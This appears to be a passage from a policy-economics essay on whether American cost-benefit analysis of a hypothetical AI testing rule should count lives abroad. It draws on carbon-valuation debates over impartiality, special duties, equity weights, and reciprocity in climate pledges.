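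A treaty with a specific target would have a much larger effect. In 2009 the United Kingdom began valuing carbon at the cost of meeting its emissions goals, which came from the Kyoto Protocol, European Union policy and its own Climate Change Act. As Gayer and Viscusi point out, this avoids the question of standing, because analysts no longer have to add up anyone's climate losses. The official central value in 2014 was £4.48 a ton, and the government projected that it would reach £77.66 in 2030 as the goals became more demanding. If a treaty fixed the tests that AI models had to pass, agencies could likewise look for the cheapest way to carry them out, without putting a value on domestic or foreign lives.

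## Is there a moral case for counting people abroad?

American law lets some agencies count people abroad, but whether they should is a separate question. One moral reason is that a death is equally bad wherever it happens. Another is that a country is responsible for the harm its own companies cause, even if it owes foreigners nothing else. Economists can avoid the question of duty by counting what residents would pay to protect people in other countries.

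### Impartiality

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for impartiality in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and help, even if it ruins their own clothes. Singer explains this with the principle that people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. The principle doesn't mention distance or nationality, so it also covers a child on another continent.

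The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies a similar view to regulation. In his book *Climate Justice* (2025), he defends giving people's losses equal weight wherever they live. Rowell notes that Sunstein was President Obama's "Regulatory Czar" when the working group developed its global carbon values.

Counting people abroad equally greatly lowers the cost per life saved of the hypothetical AI testing rule, which would cost $20 billion and save about 343 Americans and 7,860 people abroad. The cost falls from $58 million per life, far more than agencies normally spend to save one, to $2.4 million.

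An impartial official would also have to ask what else $20 billion could do. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best health charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 a life, $20 billion would save four million people, nearly 500 times as many as the testing rule. But the money would come from AI companies and their customers, not the agency, and they wouldn't give it to health charities if the agency dropped the rule. When the only choice is between the rule and no rule, an impartial official should adopt the rule. The comparison with health charities is a more serious challenge to tax-funded safety research.

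### Special duties to fellow citizens

Hardly anyone is impartial in private life. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons even though the same money would do more good for a stranger's child. Many people think citizens have a similar but weaker claim on one another, because they pay into the same institutions and obey the same laws. On this view, a government should do more for its own people than for people abroad.

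Special duties to fellow citizens can justify giving foreigners less weight, but a domestic-only analysis gives them none. A father may pay for piano lessons for only his own children, but he still has to brake for other people's children.

The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), argued that special duties to compatriots are a way of dividing up duties that everyone owes to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. The arrangement works only if each person's assigned protector is able to protect them. Kenya's government can build roads and clinics for Kenyans, but it can't order a company in California to test its models. If Goodin is right, the duty to protect Kenyans from those models then passes to a government that can regulate the company, which for American AI companies is the United States.

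Another reply to impartiality is that a government acts as its citizens' agent, like a lawyer or a trustee. A trustee who gave the family's money to a more deserving family would betray her duty. This is a good reason for an agency not to build clinics abroad without asking Congress. But an agent has no more rights than the people she acts for. A lawyer who is free to refuse her client's neighbor as a client still may not help her client poison the neighbor's well. Likewise, if Americans have no right to endanger Kenyans, they can't give their government that right.

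### Harming and failing to help

Most people think pushing someone into a pond is worse than failing to pull him out, even if he is a stranger. So someone who rejects Singer's duty to rescue can still accept a duty not to harm. Responsibility for harm is therefore a stronger basis than impartiality for counting foreigners in an AI rule, because it requires much less agreement about what people owe one another.

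*On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* (Anthoff and Tol, 2007) distinguishes an altruist, who cares about foreigners' welfare whatever affects it, from a "good neighbor", who cares only about her own effect on it. If a harvest fails in Chad, the good neighbor has to count only the part of the loss that her emissions caused.

An absolute duty not to harm would be unworkable. Anthoff and Tol point out that it would require a country to cut its emissions to zero. It would also forbid an AI company to release a model with any chance of killing a foreigner. Governments don't protect even their own residents that strictly. They allow cars, for example, despite fatal accidents. Anthoff and Tol's good neighbor instead weighs foreign losses against the cost of preventing them. They note that ordinary health and safety policy already gives foreign visitors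 the same protection as citizens. A Kenyan tourist in Ohio has the same claim to safe drinking water as anyone else there, and it would be odd if an American company could expose her to more risk once she had flown home.

A government that lets a company harm people abroad bears some responsibility for the harm, even though the company causes it, just as a father bears some responsibility if he lets his son throw stones at the neighbors' windows. The government's responsibility is greatest where nobody else has the power to stop the harm.

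A better objection is that foreigners also gain from American AI. A hospital in Nairobi that uses an American model gets something in return for the risk. But a catastrophe would also kill people who had never used the model, and the hospital can't accept the risk on their behalf.

### What residents would pay to protect foreigners

If an agency counts what Americans would pay to save foreign lives, the testing rule covers its cost only if they value a foreign life at 21% or more of an American one. That condition looks less demanding when stated as an amount per person. The rule's $3.4 billion benefit to Americans leaves $16.6 billion of the cost uncovered, or about $48 for each American resident. The rule therefore covers its cost only if the average American would pay that amount, once, to save 7,860 people abroad.

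Charitable giving probably understates how much Americans would pay to save lives abroad. A person who donates $48 to a project that costs $2.1 million a life saves almost nobody by herself, but under the rule everyone else contributes too. Lives saved abroad are a public good for all the Americans who care about them, and people give too little to public goods when each decides alone. On the other hand, someone who wants to save foreign lives could do so for far less through a health charity, so she might reasonably refuse to pay $2.1 million a life for this rule.

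Protecting people according to how much Americans like them is also uncomfortable, because a duty not to harm people does not depend on whether anyone likes them. Canadians would probably get more protection than North Koreans. Some Americans might even pay to see an enemy country worse off, and an analyst who counts goodwill needs a reason to leave out spite. The question of whether to count spite resembles the dispute over the thief's gains, and willingness-to-pay figures can't settle it either.

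### Caring about welfare and caring about safety

Some economists would leave altruism out of cost-benefit analysis because they think including it counts the same benefit twice. Whether they are right depends on what altruists care about. The Kenyan nurse in Ohio and her sister in Nairobi are a simple example.

Suppose a safety measure costs $120 and would lower the sister's risk of dying. The sister would pay at most $100 for it. The nurse cares about her sister's welfare as her sister judges it, and values each dollar's worth of gain to her sister at 30 cents. An analyst asks the nurse how much she values her sister's extra safety, and she says $30. The analyst adds this to the sister's $100, gets $130, and approves the measure.

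But no way of dividing the bill leaves both women better off. If the sister pays all of it, she is $20 worse off, which the nurse feels as a loss of $6. If the nurse pays $30 and the sister pays $90, the sister gains $10, but that gain is worth only $3 to the nurse, who is $27 worse off. The analyst's mistake was to count the nurse's concern for her sister's safety but ignore her concern for her sister's money.

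Now suppose the nurse cares about her sister's safety but not her sister's finances, and would pay $30 to make her sister safer. If the nurse pays $27 and the sister pays $93, the nurse is $3 better off and the sister $7 better off, so this time the analyst was right to add the $30.

Economists call the nurse's concern for her sister's welfare pure altruism, and her concern for her sister's safety in particular a kind of paternalistic altruism. Theodore Bergstrom and Michael Jones-Lee developed the main results in the 1980s and 1990s. The usual conclusion is that analysts should count concern for safety but leave out pure altruism.

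That conclusion assumes the analysis already includes the sister's $100, as a global analysis does. A domestic-only analysis leaves it out, so counting the nurse's $30 there double-counts nothing, whichever kind of altruist she is. If the measure cost Americans only $20, the nurse could pay the full cost and still be $10 better off, and her sister would be $100 better off. An agency can count foreigners directly or count Americans' concern for them, but it should add the two only if that concern is specifically for foreigners' safety.

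### What foreign aid implies about the weight

There is little direct evidence on how much weight Americans give foreigners, but a country's aid budget is an indirect measure. Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, built a model of 118 countries with about 93% of the world's population. They calculated the income tax that a world government would choose if it gave everyone equal weight. That government would tax earnings at 62%, pay everyone $3,112, and send $16,432 abroad for each American. Actual American aid in 1998 was $33 per American.

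They then calculated how little the United States would have to value foreigners' welfare for its actual aid to be the right amount. On average, it would have to value a foreigner's welfare at 16% of an American's. The weight was 82% for the French, 8% for Poles, 0.35% for Indians and 0.05% for Ethiopians.

Applying the 16% average to the testing rule would add about $12.6 billion for foreign lives to the $3.4 billion for American ones. The $16 billion total is below the $20 billion cost, so the rule would still fail a cost-benefit test, though by much less than if foreigners counted for nothing.

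This estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Kopczuk and colleagues could not separate indifference to foreigners from a belief that aid is wasted. If only 5% of the money reached Ethiopians, the weight on their welfare would be 1%, 20 times as high. The results also depend on how strongly governments are assumed to dislike inequality. Assuming a weaker dislike raises the weight on Indians' welfare to 2.35%, and assuming a stronger one lowers it to 0.01%.

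The method also gives poorer countries lower weights almost automatically. A dollar does much more good in Ethiopia than in Poland, so in the model, a government that sends hardly any money to either must care less about Ethiopians. The gap between the two weights mostly reflects how poor Ethiopia is, and is weak evidence of what Americans think of Ethiopians.

Voters also didn't clearly choose the aid budget. In a 2010 poll by WorldPublicOpinion.org, the median American guessed that foreign aid took up 25% of the federal budget and thought 10% would be appropriate. The true figure was about 1%. The 10% answer is a reason to doubt that the small aid budget shows how little Americans value foreigners. It isn't good evidence of generosity, though, because respondents didn't have to pay anything and many thought they were asking for a cut.

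Even a perfect estimate of the weight people give foreigners, if drawn from aid data, would measure their willingness to help foreigners rather than their willingness to avoid harming them. Someone who gives nothing to strangers may still drive carefully when strangers are crossing the road. A low weight from aid data is therefore relevant when the government considers paying to protect foreigners from other countries' AI systems, but it is of very little use in deciding how to count the risk that American companies impose on them.

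### Why a poor person's dollar can count for more

Because losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one, equity weighting can make foreign losses count for more than their value in dollars. A national government can write the weight on a foreigner's dollar as

w = (y_US / y)^η

where y is average income in the foreigner's country, y_US is average American income, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When η is 0, every dollar counts the same. When η is 1, a dollar lost in a country with a tenth of American income counts as $10.

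Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has recommended equity weights for climate damage since 2007. Its current handbook, Eser, Matthey and Bünger (2025), *Handbuch Umweltkosten*, uses the same rule with German income as the base. A €1 loss counts ten times as much in a country where people earn €500 a year as in one where they earn €5,000, because it is ten times as large a share of their income. The agency values a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at €990 if future people's welfare counts as much as that of people today, and at €345 if it counts for 1% less with each year of delay. The agency's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* describes the method as estimating costs as if the whole world had German incomes.

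The German agency weights losses so that effects on everyone's welfare count equally. Eser and colleagues say the weights would be unnecessary if those who caused the damage promptly compensated the victims, but they consider this unrealistic. A German who destroys a €1,000 house in a poor country and pays for it has made up for the loss. If she doesn't pay, the family is much worse off than a German family that lost €1,000.

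*Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon* (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024) found that weighting losses by income raises the American carbon value about eightfold. Median income in the United States is above roughly the 90th percentile of world income, as Iiyama notes in a summary of the article, so the losses of more than nine in ten people would count for more than a typical American's. *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol) found that weighting can also change the sign of the estimate, turning a net gain from emissions into a net loss or the reverse. These findings are not very independent, because David Anthoff worked on both studies and also did the modeling behind the German values.

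### Whose income is the base

Equity weights already had a long history in national cost-benefit analysis when economists brought them into international climate policy in the 1990s. The economists assumed an imaginary world government that would compare each country's income with the world average. Anthoff and Tol object to national governments using that version. In their data, average income was $37,317 in the United States and $8,580 in the world, so with η at 1 the US government would count a dollar lost by an American as only 23 cents, undercounting losses to the people it represents. Anthoff and Tol therefore count domestic losses at their ordinary domestic value and apply weights only to losses abroad. The German agency avoids the problem in the same way by using German income as the base.

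They then calculated what a ton of carbon would cost the United States under different moral positions. The figures are in 1995 dollars per ton of carbon. A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so the figures are not comparable with the official American values, which are per ton of carbon dioxide.

| What the US government counts | Value per ton of carbon |
|---|---|
| Damage at home only | $0.91 |
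| Damage at home, plus foreigners' lost welfare at a tenth of full weight | $13.35 |
| Damage at home, plus the compensation it would owe foreigners | $33.76 |
| Damage at home, plus foreigners' lost welfare at full weight | $125.27 |
| For comparison, damage everywhere without equity weights | $15.56 |

The good neighbor's value of $125.27 is eight times the unweighted world total because most of the damage falls on people much poorer than Americans. An American government that cared about foreigners only a tenth as much as about its own people would still use a value of $13.35, nearly as high as the unweighted total. In the model, most of the case for a high carbon price therefore remains even when a government strongly favors its own people.

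The compensation figure uses no equity weights, since the victims are compensated for their losses. It still exceeds the unweighted total because of discounting. In the model, American incomes grow more slowly than incomes in most poor countries, so Americans have a lower discount rate and their future payments have a higher present value.

All these values come from an old version of one climate model, FUND, and they are sensitive to η. With the discount rate held fixed, the good neighbor's value is $41 when η is 0.5 and $430 when it is 1.5. Anthoff and Tol think politicians should choose among the moral positions. That seems right, but the result also depends on η, which few politicians have an opinion about.

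### Equity weights when the loss is a life

For an AI catastrophe, equity weights matter most if the agency has already scaled the value of a foreign life to income. If it does so at market exchange rates, the testing rule's global benefit is only about $14 billion, and the rule fails even though every foreigner has standing. The agency then values saving a life at $1 million in a country with a tenth of American income. An equity weight of 10 raises this to $10 million, the same as in the United States. Applying equity weights to every country restores the full $82 billion, and the rule passes.

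With η at 1, then, equity weighting exactly undoes the income scaling, so an agency that wants to treat all lives equally could skip both steps and use the American value for everyone. If η is 1.5, the weight is about 32, and saving a life in the poor country counts for about $32 million, three times as much as saving an American. That is hard to defend on any of the moral grounds for counting foreigners, since impartiality implies equal weight and special duties to compatriots imply less weight for foreigners. Equity weights make more sense for valuing lost money and houses than for valuing a poor person's life above a rich person's.

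Agencies also can't apply the weights only where they like the result. Anthoff and Tol say that a government must use equity weights in all its decisions or in none. Prest and colleagues explain that the 2023 American guidelines made the weights optional but required any agency that used them to weight all costs and benefits. Weighting the costs of an AI rule could reduce them considerably, because many shareholders in AI companies are rich. If shareholders with four times the average American income bore the whole $20 billion, an η of 1 would reduce the weighted cost to $5 billion, which is still more than the $3.4 billion benefit to Americans.

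## How much should a self-interested country value harm to the rest of the world?

A government acting only for its own residents should count foreigners' losses more when other countries respond more strongly to its policies. In theory, a strong enough response justifies counting those losses in full. Other countries' response to United States climate policy looks weaker than that, though the evidence is poor.

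### What countries do when each acts alone

Country i loses d_i from one more unit of a global harm, such as a ton of carbon dioxide or a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The world's loss, D, is the sum of d_i over all countries. For carbon, d_i is the domestic social cost of carbon and D is the global one.

Country i gains d_i from each unit it cuts. If it takes other countries' behavior as given, it makes the cheapest cuts first and stops when the next unit would cost more than d_i. Each unit is worth D to the world, so countries as a group do best if each keeps cutting until the next unit would cost more than D. A country that stops at d_i while benefiting from the others' cuts is free-riding.

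Suppose there are three countries, and a ton of emissions costs Country A $50, Country B $30 and Country C $20, so the total harm per ton, D, is $100. In each country, the first ton costs almost nothing to avoid, and the cost of avoiding another ton rises by $1 for every million tons already cut. The table shows what happens each year.

| Country | Loss per ton | Cuts acting alone | Net gain acting alone | Cuts at the joint optimum | Net gain at the joint optimum |
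|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 50 million tons | $3.75 billion | 100 million tons | $10 billion |
| B | $30 | 30 million tons | $2.55 billion | 100 million tons | $4 billion |
| C | $20 | 20 million tons | $1.8 billion | 100 million tons | $1 billion |
| World | $100 | 100 million tons | $8.1 billion | 300 million tons | $15 billion |

The world's gain nearly doubles at the joint optimum, but no country has an incentive to do its part. If B and C each cut 100 million tons, A can save $3.75 billion by going back to cutting 50 million, and it suffers only $2.5 billion in extra damage. For A and B this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. C would rather everyone acted alone, because at the joint optimum it pays as much as A but gains less from each ton cut.

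A country that adopts the global value alone loses money if no other country responds. If A prices emissions at $100 while B and C change nothing, A is $1.25 billion a year worse off, and B and C together gain $2.5 billion.

### How much reciprocity would justify the global value

Now suppose other countries respond. Each unit that country i cuts leads the rest of the world to cut r more units. Country i gains d_i from its own unit and another d_i from each of the r units elsewhere, so its gain per unit is

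d_i(1 + r)

This is its strategic valuation, the value that best serves its own interest once it considers how others respond. With no response, r is 0 and the strategic valuation is just the domestic value. It reaches the global value D when

r = D/d_i − 1

Country A bears half the world's losses, so it needs an r of 1 for D to be the best value to place on the harm. Country C bears a fifth, so it needs an r of 4. If r is above the level a country needs, the country would do best to value the harm at more than D.

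An agency often has to choose between two official numbers, the domestic d_i and the global D. If it uses D, it will make some cuts that cost the country more than they are worth to it, and if it uses d_i, it will miss some cuts that were worth making. When costs rise in a straight line, as in the example, the two mistakes are equally expensive if the strategic valuation is halfway between d_i and D. The country therefore needs less reciprocity to justify using D, which serves it better than d_i once r exceeds half the figure in the formula.

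| Country's share of the harm | r at which the global value is the best one | r at which the global value beats the domestic one |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 14% | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 4% | 24 | 12 |

The 23%, 14% and 10% rows cover much of the range of estimates for the American share of climate damage. The 4% row is close to the American share of the loss if a catastrophe killed everyone and each life had the same value.

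An r of 24 is high, but a particular measure may need a much lower one. The hypothetical AI testing rule costs $20 billion and is worth $3.4 billion to Americans. It breaks even for them at an r of about 4.9, which means other countries would have to respond by reducing risk nearly five times as much as the rule itself does.

All of this assumes that r counts only cuts that would not have happened anyway, and that the countries making those cuts pay for them. It also assumes that each unit of harm does the same damage regardless of the total, and that r is the same for every unit cut, although other countries might ignore a small cut but agree to a treaty after a large one.

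The value of r could also be negative. Gayer and Viscusi warn that American cuts might let other countries, particularly poorer ones, do less. Production might also move to places with looser rules. If r is −0.2, Country A should value a ton at $40, less than its own domestic loss. A race between AI developers in different countries could have a similar effect.

The country doesn't need to be certain about r, though. Its gain is proportional to r, so an even chance that r is 6 or 0 gives the same expected gain as r being 3 for certain.

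### Kotchen's domestic, global and preferred values

Matthew Kotchen, an economist at Yale, worked out the theory for carbon in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (2018). He defines the domestic and global values as d_i and D, and finds that countries acting alone emit too much, as in the example. His main result is that a country can still serve its own interest by using more than its domestic value, and perhaps the full global value.

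The reciprocity formula above is one way to arrive at the global value. Kotchen calls this a "knife-edge" case, since the global value is exactly right only if the expected response equals the ratio of everyone else's losses to the country's own. In the figures he uses, which average three climate models, the United States bears $4.24 of a $40 global value, so it would need to expect other countries to cut 8.4 tons for each ton it cuts. He concedes that a country's belief about how others will respond is arbitrary and may be wrong, but argues that assuming no response is arbitrary too, and perhaps harder to defend when many countries promise cuts on the understanding that others will do the same.

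The other way is repetition. Suppose A, B and C choose their emissions every year, and agree that if anyone cuts less than 100 million tons, they will all permanently go back to acting alone. If A cheats, it gains $1.25 billion that year and loses $6.25 billion in every later year, so it has little reason to. B would gain $2.45 billion once and then lose $1.45 billion a year, so it keeps the agreement only if it values a dollar next year at 63 cents or more today. C does better with no agreement and won't stay unless the others pay it at least $800 million a year.

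Kotchen's conditions are therefore that countries deal with each other repeatedly, know what the others are doing and care enough about the future. In his simulation of carbon policy, moving every country to the global value would cut emissions by 22%, and more than a quarter of the reduction would come from China. India would gain the most, while China, South Africa and a region he calls Eurasia would need payments to avoid ending up worse off.

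Meeting these conditions makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In the same model, every country acting alone every year is also a stable outcome, no matter how much countries care about the future. Kotchen therefore shows that counting the world's losses can be in a country's interest, but whether it is depends on what other countries do.

Countries may also doubt the threat of retaliation that holds the agreement together. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* argues that climate treaties fail because countries can't limit their retaliation to the country that cheated. If B cheats and A responds by emitting more, A harms itself and C as well as B. In the example, punishing B costs A $6.25 billion a year, so B may reasonably doubt that A would do it. According to the paper, agreements are more promising when members can deny a cheat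 some benefit that only members enjoy. Kotchen mentions one such proposal, the economist William Nordhaus's "climate club", which would put trade penalties on countries outside it.

Kotchen also defines each country's preferred value as the one it would choose if every country had to use the same value. In the three-country example, A would choose $150, B $90 and C $60. A wants a price above the world's true loss because it would benefit from the extra cuts in B and C without paying for them. The reciprocity formula gives these values when an agreement fixes r at 2, since each ton cut at home comes with one ton cut in each of the other two countries.

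In Kotchen's simulation, where the true global value is $40, countries' preferred values range from $13 for Eurasia to $91 for India. Every country prefers a value higher than its own domestic one. A majority vote would produce $45. The highest value that would leave every country at least as well off as when each acts alone is $21, about half the true global value, because Eurasia would be worse off with anything higher. United Nations climate talks work by consensus, so $21 may be more realistic than $45.

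### Howard and Schwartz's case for going first

*Think Global* (Howard and Schwartz, 2017) draws on several ideas from game theory to argue that the United States should use a global carbon value because doing so will encourage other countries to cut emissions.

In a coordination game, each player wants to do whatever the others do, like two drivers who meet on a narrow road and have to swerve to the same side. If climate negotiations work like this, an early American commitment makes cooperation look more likely, and other governments become more willing to join in. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can do well with tit-for-tat, which means copying the other side's last move. Howard and Schwartz saw the global value as a way to match the several countries that already counted worldwide damage at the time. Dropping it would suggest to those countries that they may ignore the harm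 they do to Americans.

Fairness may also affect how easily countries can make deals. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept a penny, but people often reject offers below 20% of the total, and first players in industrialized countries typically offer about half. Howard and Schwartz think a country that counts the full damage from its emissions will likewise look fairer and find it easier to make deals.

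They concede that economists have no consensus on which game describes climate negotiations, and they cite an article that found 25 candidates. They also think partial reciprocity could be enough, which is less than the formula for the full global value requires. They read Kopp and Mignone (2013) as showing that a country's best price can come close to the global value even when others only partly reciprocate, if each further cut brings a smaller benefit than the last.

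Officials in the Obama administration reasoned similarly. Howard and Schwartz quote Michael Greenstone, a former chief economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, who said that the United States had spent 15 to 20 years telling other countries "You guys go first", without success. He also said the United States would probably drop the rules if it learned that China would never cut its emissions. Jason Furman, who chaired the council, described the global number as a kind of proxy for the policy changes abroad that an American rule would bring about. In 2008, under President George W. Bush, EPA had already described climate policy as an "assurance" game, in which each country wants to keep taking part as long as the others do.

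Two parts of this case are weaker than they appear. Howard and Schwartz estimate that foreign pledges to cut emissions, if kept, would be worth $54 billion to $544 billion to the United States between 2015 and 2030. The estimate does not show how many of those cuts depend on the United States, let alone on a number in its regulatory analyses.

They also quote an early version of Kotchen's article (2016) as finding that every country has a "strategic" carbon value above its domestic one. The 2018 article renamed this the "preferred" value and makes clear that it assumes every country complies. The finding supports negotiating a common value, but a country that adopts such a value alone and gets no response is in the same position as Country A when it lost $1.25 billion a year.

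### Measuring the response to American pledges

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country pledged to limit its emissions. Rhodium Group's *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US* used these pledges to estimate r. The research firm calculated each country's pledged cut by subtracting the country's pledged emissions from a forecast made just before the agreement. It left out pledges that depended on foreign money or technology, pledges it couldn't quantify, and pledges so weak that countries would have met them anyway.

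The United States pledged to cut 6.2 to 7.6 billion tons of emissions between 2015 and 2030, and other countries pledged to cut 42 to 46 billion, or 6.1 to 6.8 tons for every American ton. The first Trump administration valued the domestic harm from a ton emitted in 2030 at $8.52. At these ratios, a ton cut in the United States is worth $60 to $67 to Americans, about the same as the Obama administration's global value of $62. Under the formula above, the ratio needed to match that global value was 6.2, so the pledges were just about large enough.

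Two of the firm's researchers later repeated the exercise with Greenstone and found a much lower ratio. Their paper, *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Houser, Larsen and Greenstone 2023), used another baseline from the same forecasting agency. For the single year 2030, the United States had pledged to cut 1,350 million tons and the other countries 5,256 million, a ratio of 3.9. For the pledges countries updated in 2020 and 2021, the ratio was 2.5 to 3.0, depending on the baseline. For promises to reach net zero emissions, measured in 2050, it was 7.0 to 10.8. Those promises are the easiest to make because few of the politicians making them will still be in office in 2050.

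R Street Institute's *Are other countries reciprocating U.S. climate promises?* implies a much lower r of 0.4. It looked at the pledges made after President Biden raised the American target in 2021. A few other large emitters raised their targets too, but 71% of the newly promised cuts for 2030 were American. R Street counted only the promises made by the time of its analysis, while Houser and colleagues included a fuller round of updates.

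The table applies each ratio to the same domestic value of $8.52, in 2019 dollars.

| Estimate of the response | r | Value to Americans of cutting one ton |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | $8.52 |
| R Street, new pledges after Biden's | 0.4 | $12 |
| Houser and colleagues, updated pledges for 2030 | 2.5 to 3.0 | $30 to $34 |
| Houser and colleagues, first pledges for 2030 | 3.9 | $42 |
| Rhodium Group, first pledges for 2015 to 2030 | 6.1 to 6.8 | $60 to $67 |
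| Response needed to justify the global value | 6.2 | $62 |

Most of these figures are below the global value, but they are well above the domestic one. If an agency had to choose between the domestic value of $8.52 and the global value of $62, Americans would be better off with the global value at any r above 3.1. The ratio for the first pledges is above 3.1, and the ratios for the updated pledges are slightly below it.

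The same ratios support much less of the global value when the domestic share is smaller. In EPA's GIVE model, for example, the domestic share is $16 out of $220. An r of 3.9 raises the $16 to $78, about a third of the global figure.

All the ratios are also likely to be too high, because they are calculated as if the United States caused every ton of cuts that other countries pledged. Houser and colleagues say their estimates "cannot be considered causal", and some of those countries would surely have made pledges anyway. An analyst could calculate the same ratio for China or Europe, and each would count many of the same tons. The ratios could all be right only if the loss of any one of these participants would have caused the whole agreement to collapse. If a third of the pledges behind the 3.9 ratio depended on the United States, r would be 1.3, and cutting a ton would be worth about $20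 to Americans.

### What the critics say

The ratios compare pledges to cut emissions, and foreign ministers may never look at the carbon value in an American analysis. For that value to lead to cuts in China, it has to make an American rule stricter, the rule has to cut American emissions, and China has to respond to those cuts. The formula for r covers only the last step. If an agency adopts a global value but its rule would have passed anyway, American emissions don't change, and other countries can respond only to the agency's choice of value.

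John Graham, Art Fraas and two other economists argue in *What damages should the feds consider when regulating carbon?* (The Hill) that agencies should credit only binding agreements. They say that American regulatory analysis has long counted only the changes in behavior that current law requires, so the Paris pledges don't qualify, and that some of those pledges have gone unfulfilled. They accept that American action may lead other countries to act, but want agencies to identify which countries will cut emissions, by how much and by when.

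Gayer and Viscusi also accept that one country's cuts can lead others to cut, but they would still count only the benefits to the country's own citizens, including their gains from foreign cuts. The analyst therefore has to estimate how much an American cut changes global emissions. Howard and Schwartz reply that if reciprocity justifies using a global value, then a workable strategy for securing reciprocity should too. A country that waits for an enforceable treaty before it counts other countries' losses may never get one.

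The critics are right that agencies should estimate the foreign response directly. If an analysis reports $8.52 for the American ton and lists foreign cuts on a separate line, readers can see how much depends on a guess about China. Using the global value as a proxy hides that guess and implies an r of 6.2, whether or not anyone believes it. It also oddly assumes a stronger response when the American share of the damage is smaller.

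But counting only what the law requires is too strict. Regulators often predict voluntary behavior, such as how much more people will drive when their cars use less fuel. Treating every unenforceable promise as worthless sets r at 0, which is also a guess and probably too low. Missed pledges lower r only if other countries fall short by a larger share than the United States does. If every country delivers half of what it promised, r stays the same.

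### Has any country followed the United States?

Canada is the best evidence that a country will copy an American carbon value. The Canadian government has used carbon values in regulatory analysis since 2010, according to its *Social cost of greenhouse gas emissions*. The American working group published its first estimates that same year, and Howard and Schwartz report that Canada long followed the group's lead. In 2016 the two governments agreed to use similar values, and they and Mexico promised to align their methods. The International Monetary Fund also based the carbon value in its policy reviews on the American figures.

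Canada's example shows that the numbers spread, but not that emissions fell as a result. Canada is also an unusually close neighbor of the United States, with closely tied economies and good reasons to keep its rules similar.

European governments mostly chose their own carbon values, and if anything the United States followed them. According to the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, the British government proposed a carbon value in 2002. That was eight years before the American working group published anything. Howard and Schwartz list Britain, Sweden, Germany, Norway and the European Union as having developed or adopted their values independently. Sweden and Germany were using about $167 a ton for 2030, more than three times the American figure.

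The clearest case of a large country responding to American policy is the joint announcement of emissions targets by the United States and China in November 2014, after nine months of negotiation. By the start of the Paris conference a year later, 151 countries had announced their targets, which Houser and colleagues take as a sign that the joint announcement worked. It probably helped, but countries had already agreed in 2013 to publish their targets well before the conference, so many of the 151 would have done so anyway. In addition, China was responding to an American target offered in a negotiation, not to the social cost of carbon.

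The United States has made its cooperation conditional on what other countries do. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that didn't also commit developing countries to cut emissions. The United States later stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits only for developed countries. This is decent evidence that governments care about reciprocity, though in this case the United States was the country refusing to act first.

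The largest emitters other than the United States did not lower their ambitions after the first Trump administration switched to a domestic carbon value in 2017, as they should have if they were copying the American value. China strengthened its targets for 2030, and the European Union raised its planned cut from 40% to 55%, both before Biden announced a new American target. In 2020, with the domestic values still in force, GAO, Congress's audit office, described how Canada and Germany set their own carbon values. It also found that some American states were using estimates largely based on the federal government's earlier ones. Adopting the earlier values seems to have had more influence than withdrawing them.

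The second withdrawal went further. The United States dropped almost all dollar values for emissions and, in January 2025, began leaving the Paris Agreement again. Boyer and Gollier (2025), in *Canada and the EU*, argue that American free-riding erodes other countries' motivation, though they don't measure this effect. They want Canada and the European Union to form a coalition rather than follow the American example, and to charge for the carbon in imports so that free-riders gain no trade advantage. This would be a form of reciprocity, and it would give the United States a selfish reason to price carbon, unrelated to the climate.

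Carbon pricing has at least survived in many places. GCPP's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026), by an international group of climate policy experts, lists operating systems in China, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Mexico and elsewhere, and new ones emerging in Brazil and Türkiye. Canada dropped its carbon tax on consumers in 2025, but Canadians had been fighting over it for years. The list can't show whether prices would have been higher if the United States had stayed, or whether any government has quietly lowered the carbon value in its regulatory analyses.

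If other countries do keep cutting emissions without the United States, Americans benefit from those cuts without having to reciprocate. That would be good for the climate, but it would weaken the self-interested case for a global value, because the cuts would never have depended much on what the United States did.

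## Does free-riding weaken national incentives to regulate AI risk?

Part of the theory of free-riding on carbon applies directly to AI. A government that makes its AI companies more careful protects people everywhere. If every life has the same value, Americans get only about 4% of the benefit, so a United States acting in its own interest has reason to regulate much less than would be best for the world.

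The rest of the theory fits AI less well. Almost every country emits carbon dioxide, while a few countries, mainly the United States and China, host the companies building the most capable AI systems. Two governments can reach an agreement and check on each other more easily than 190 can. Americans are also less able to leave the work to others. If Germany and Japan cut their emissions, Americans get a slightly cooler climate without cutting their own, but neither country can do much about what happens inside a laboratory in California.

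A country that burns coal gets cheap electricity whether or not its neighbors burn coal, but much of what a country hopes to get from leading in AI, such as a stronger army or a larger share of the market, depends on being ahead of other countries. If a testing rule slows American companies, the United States could therefore lose some of that advantage as well as the money spent on the tests.

AI also differs from climate change in how the harm occurs. Each ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so one country's emissions cuts help no matter what other countries do. But a single unsafe AI system might cause a catastrophe, however careful everyone else had been.

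### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that free-riding depends on how people's contributions to a public good combine. Scott Barrett applied the idea to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

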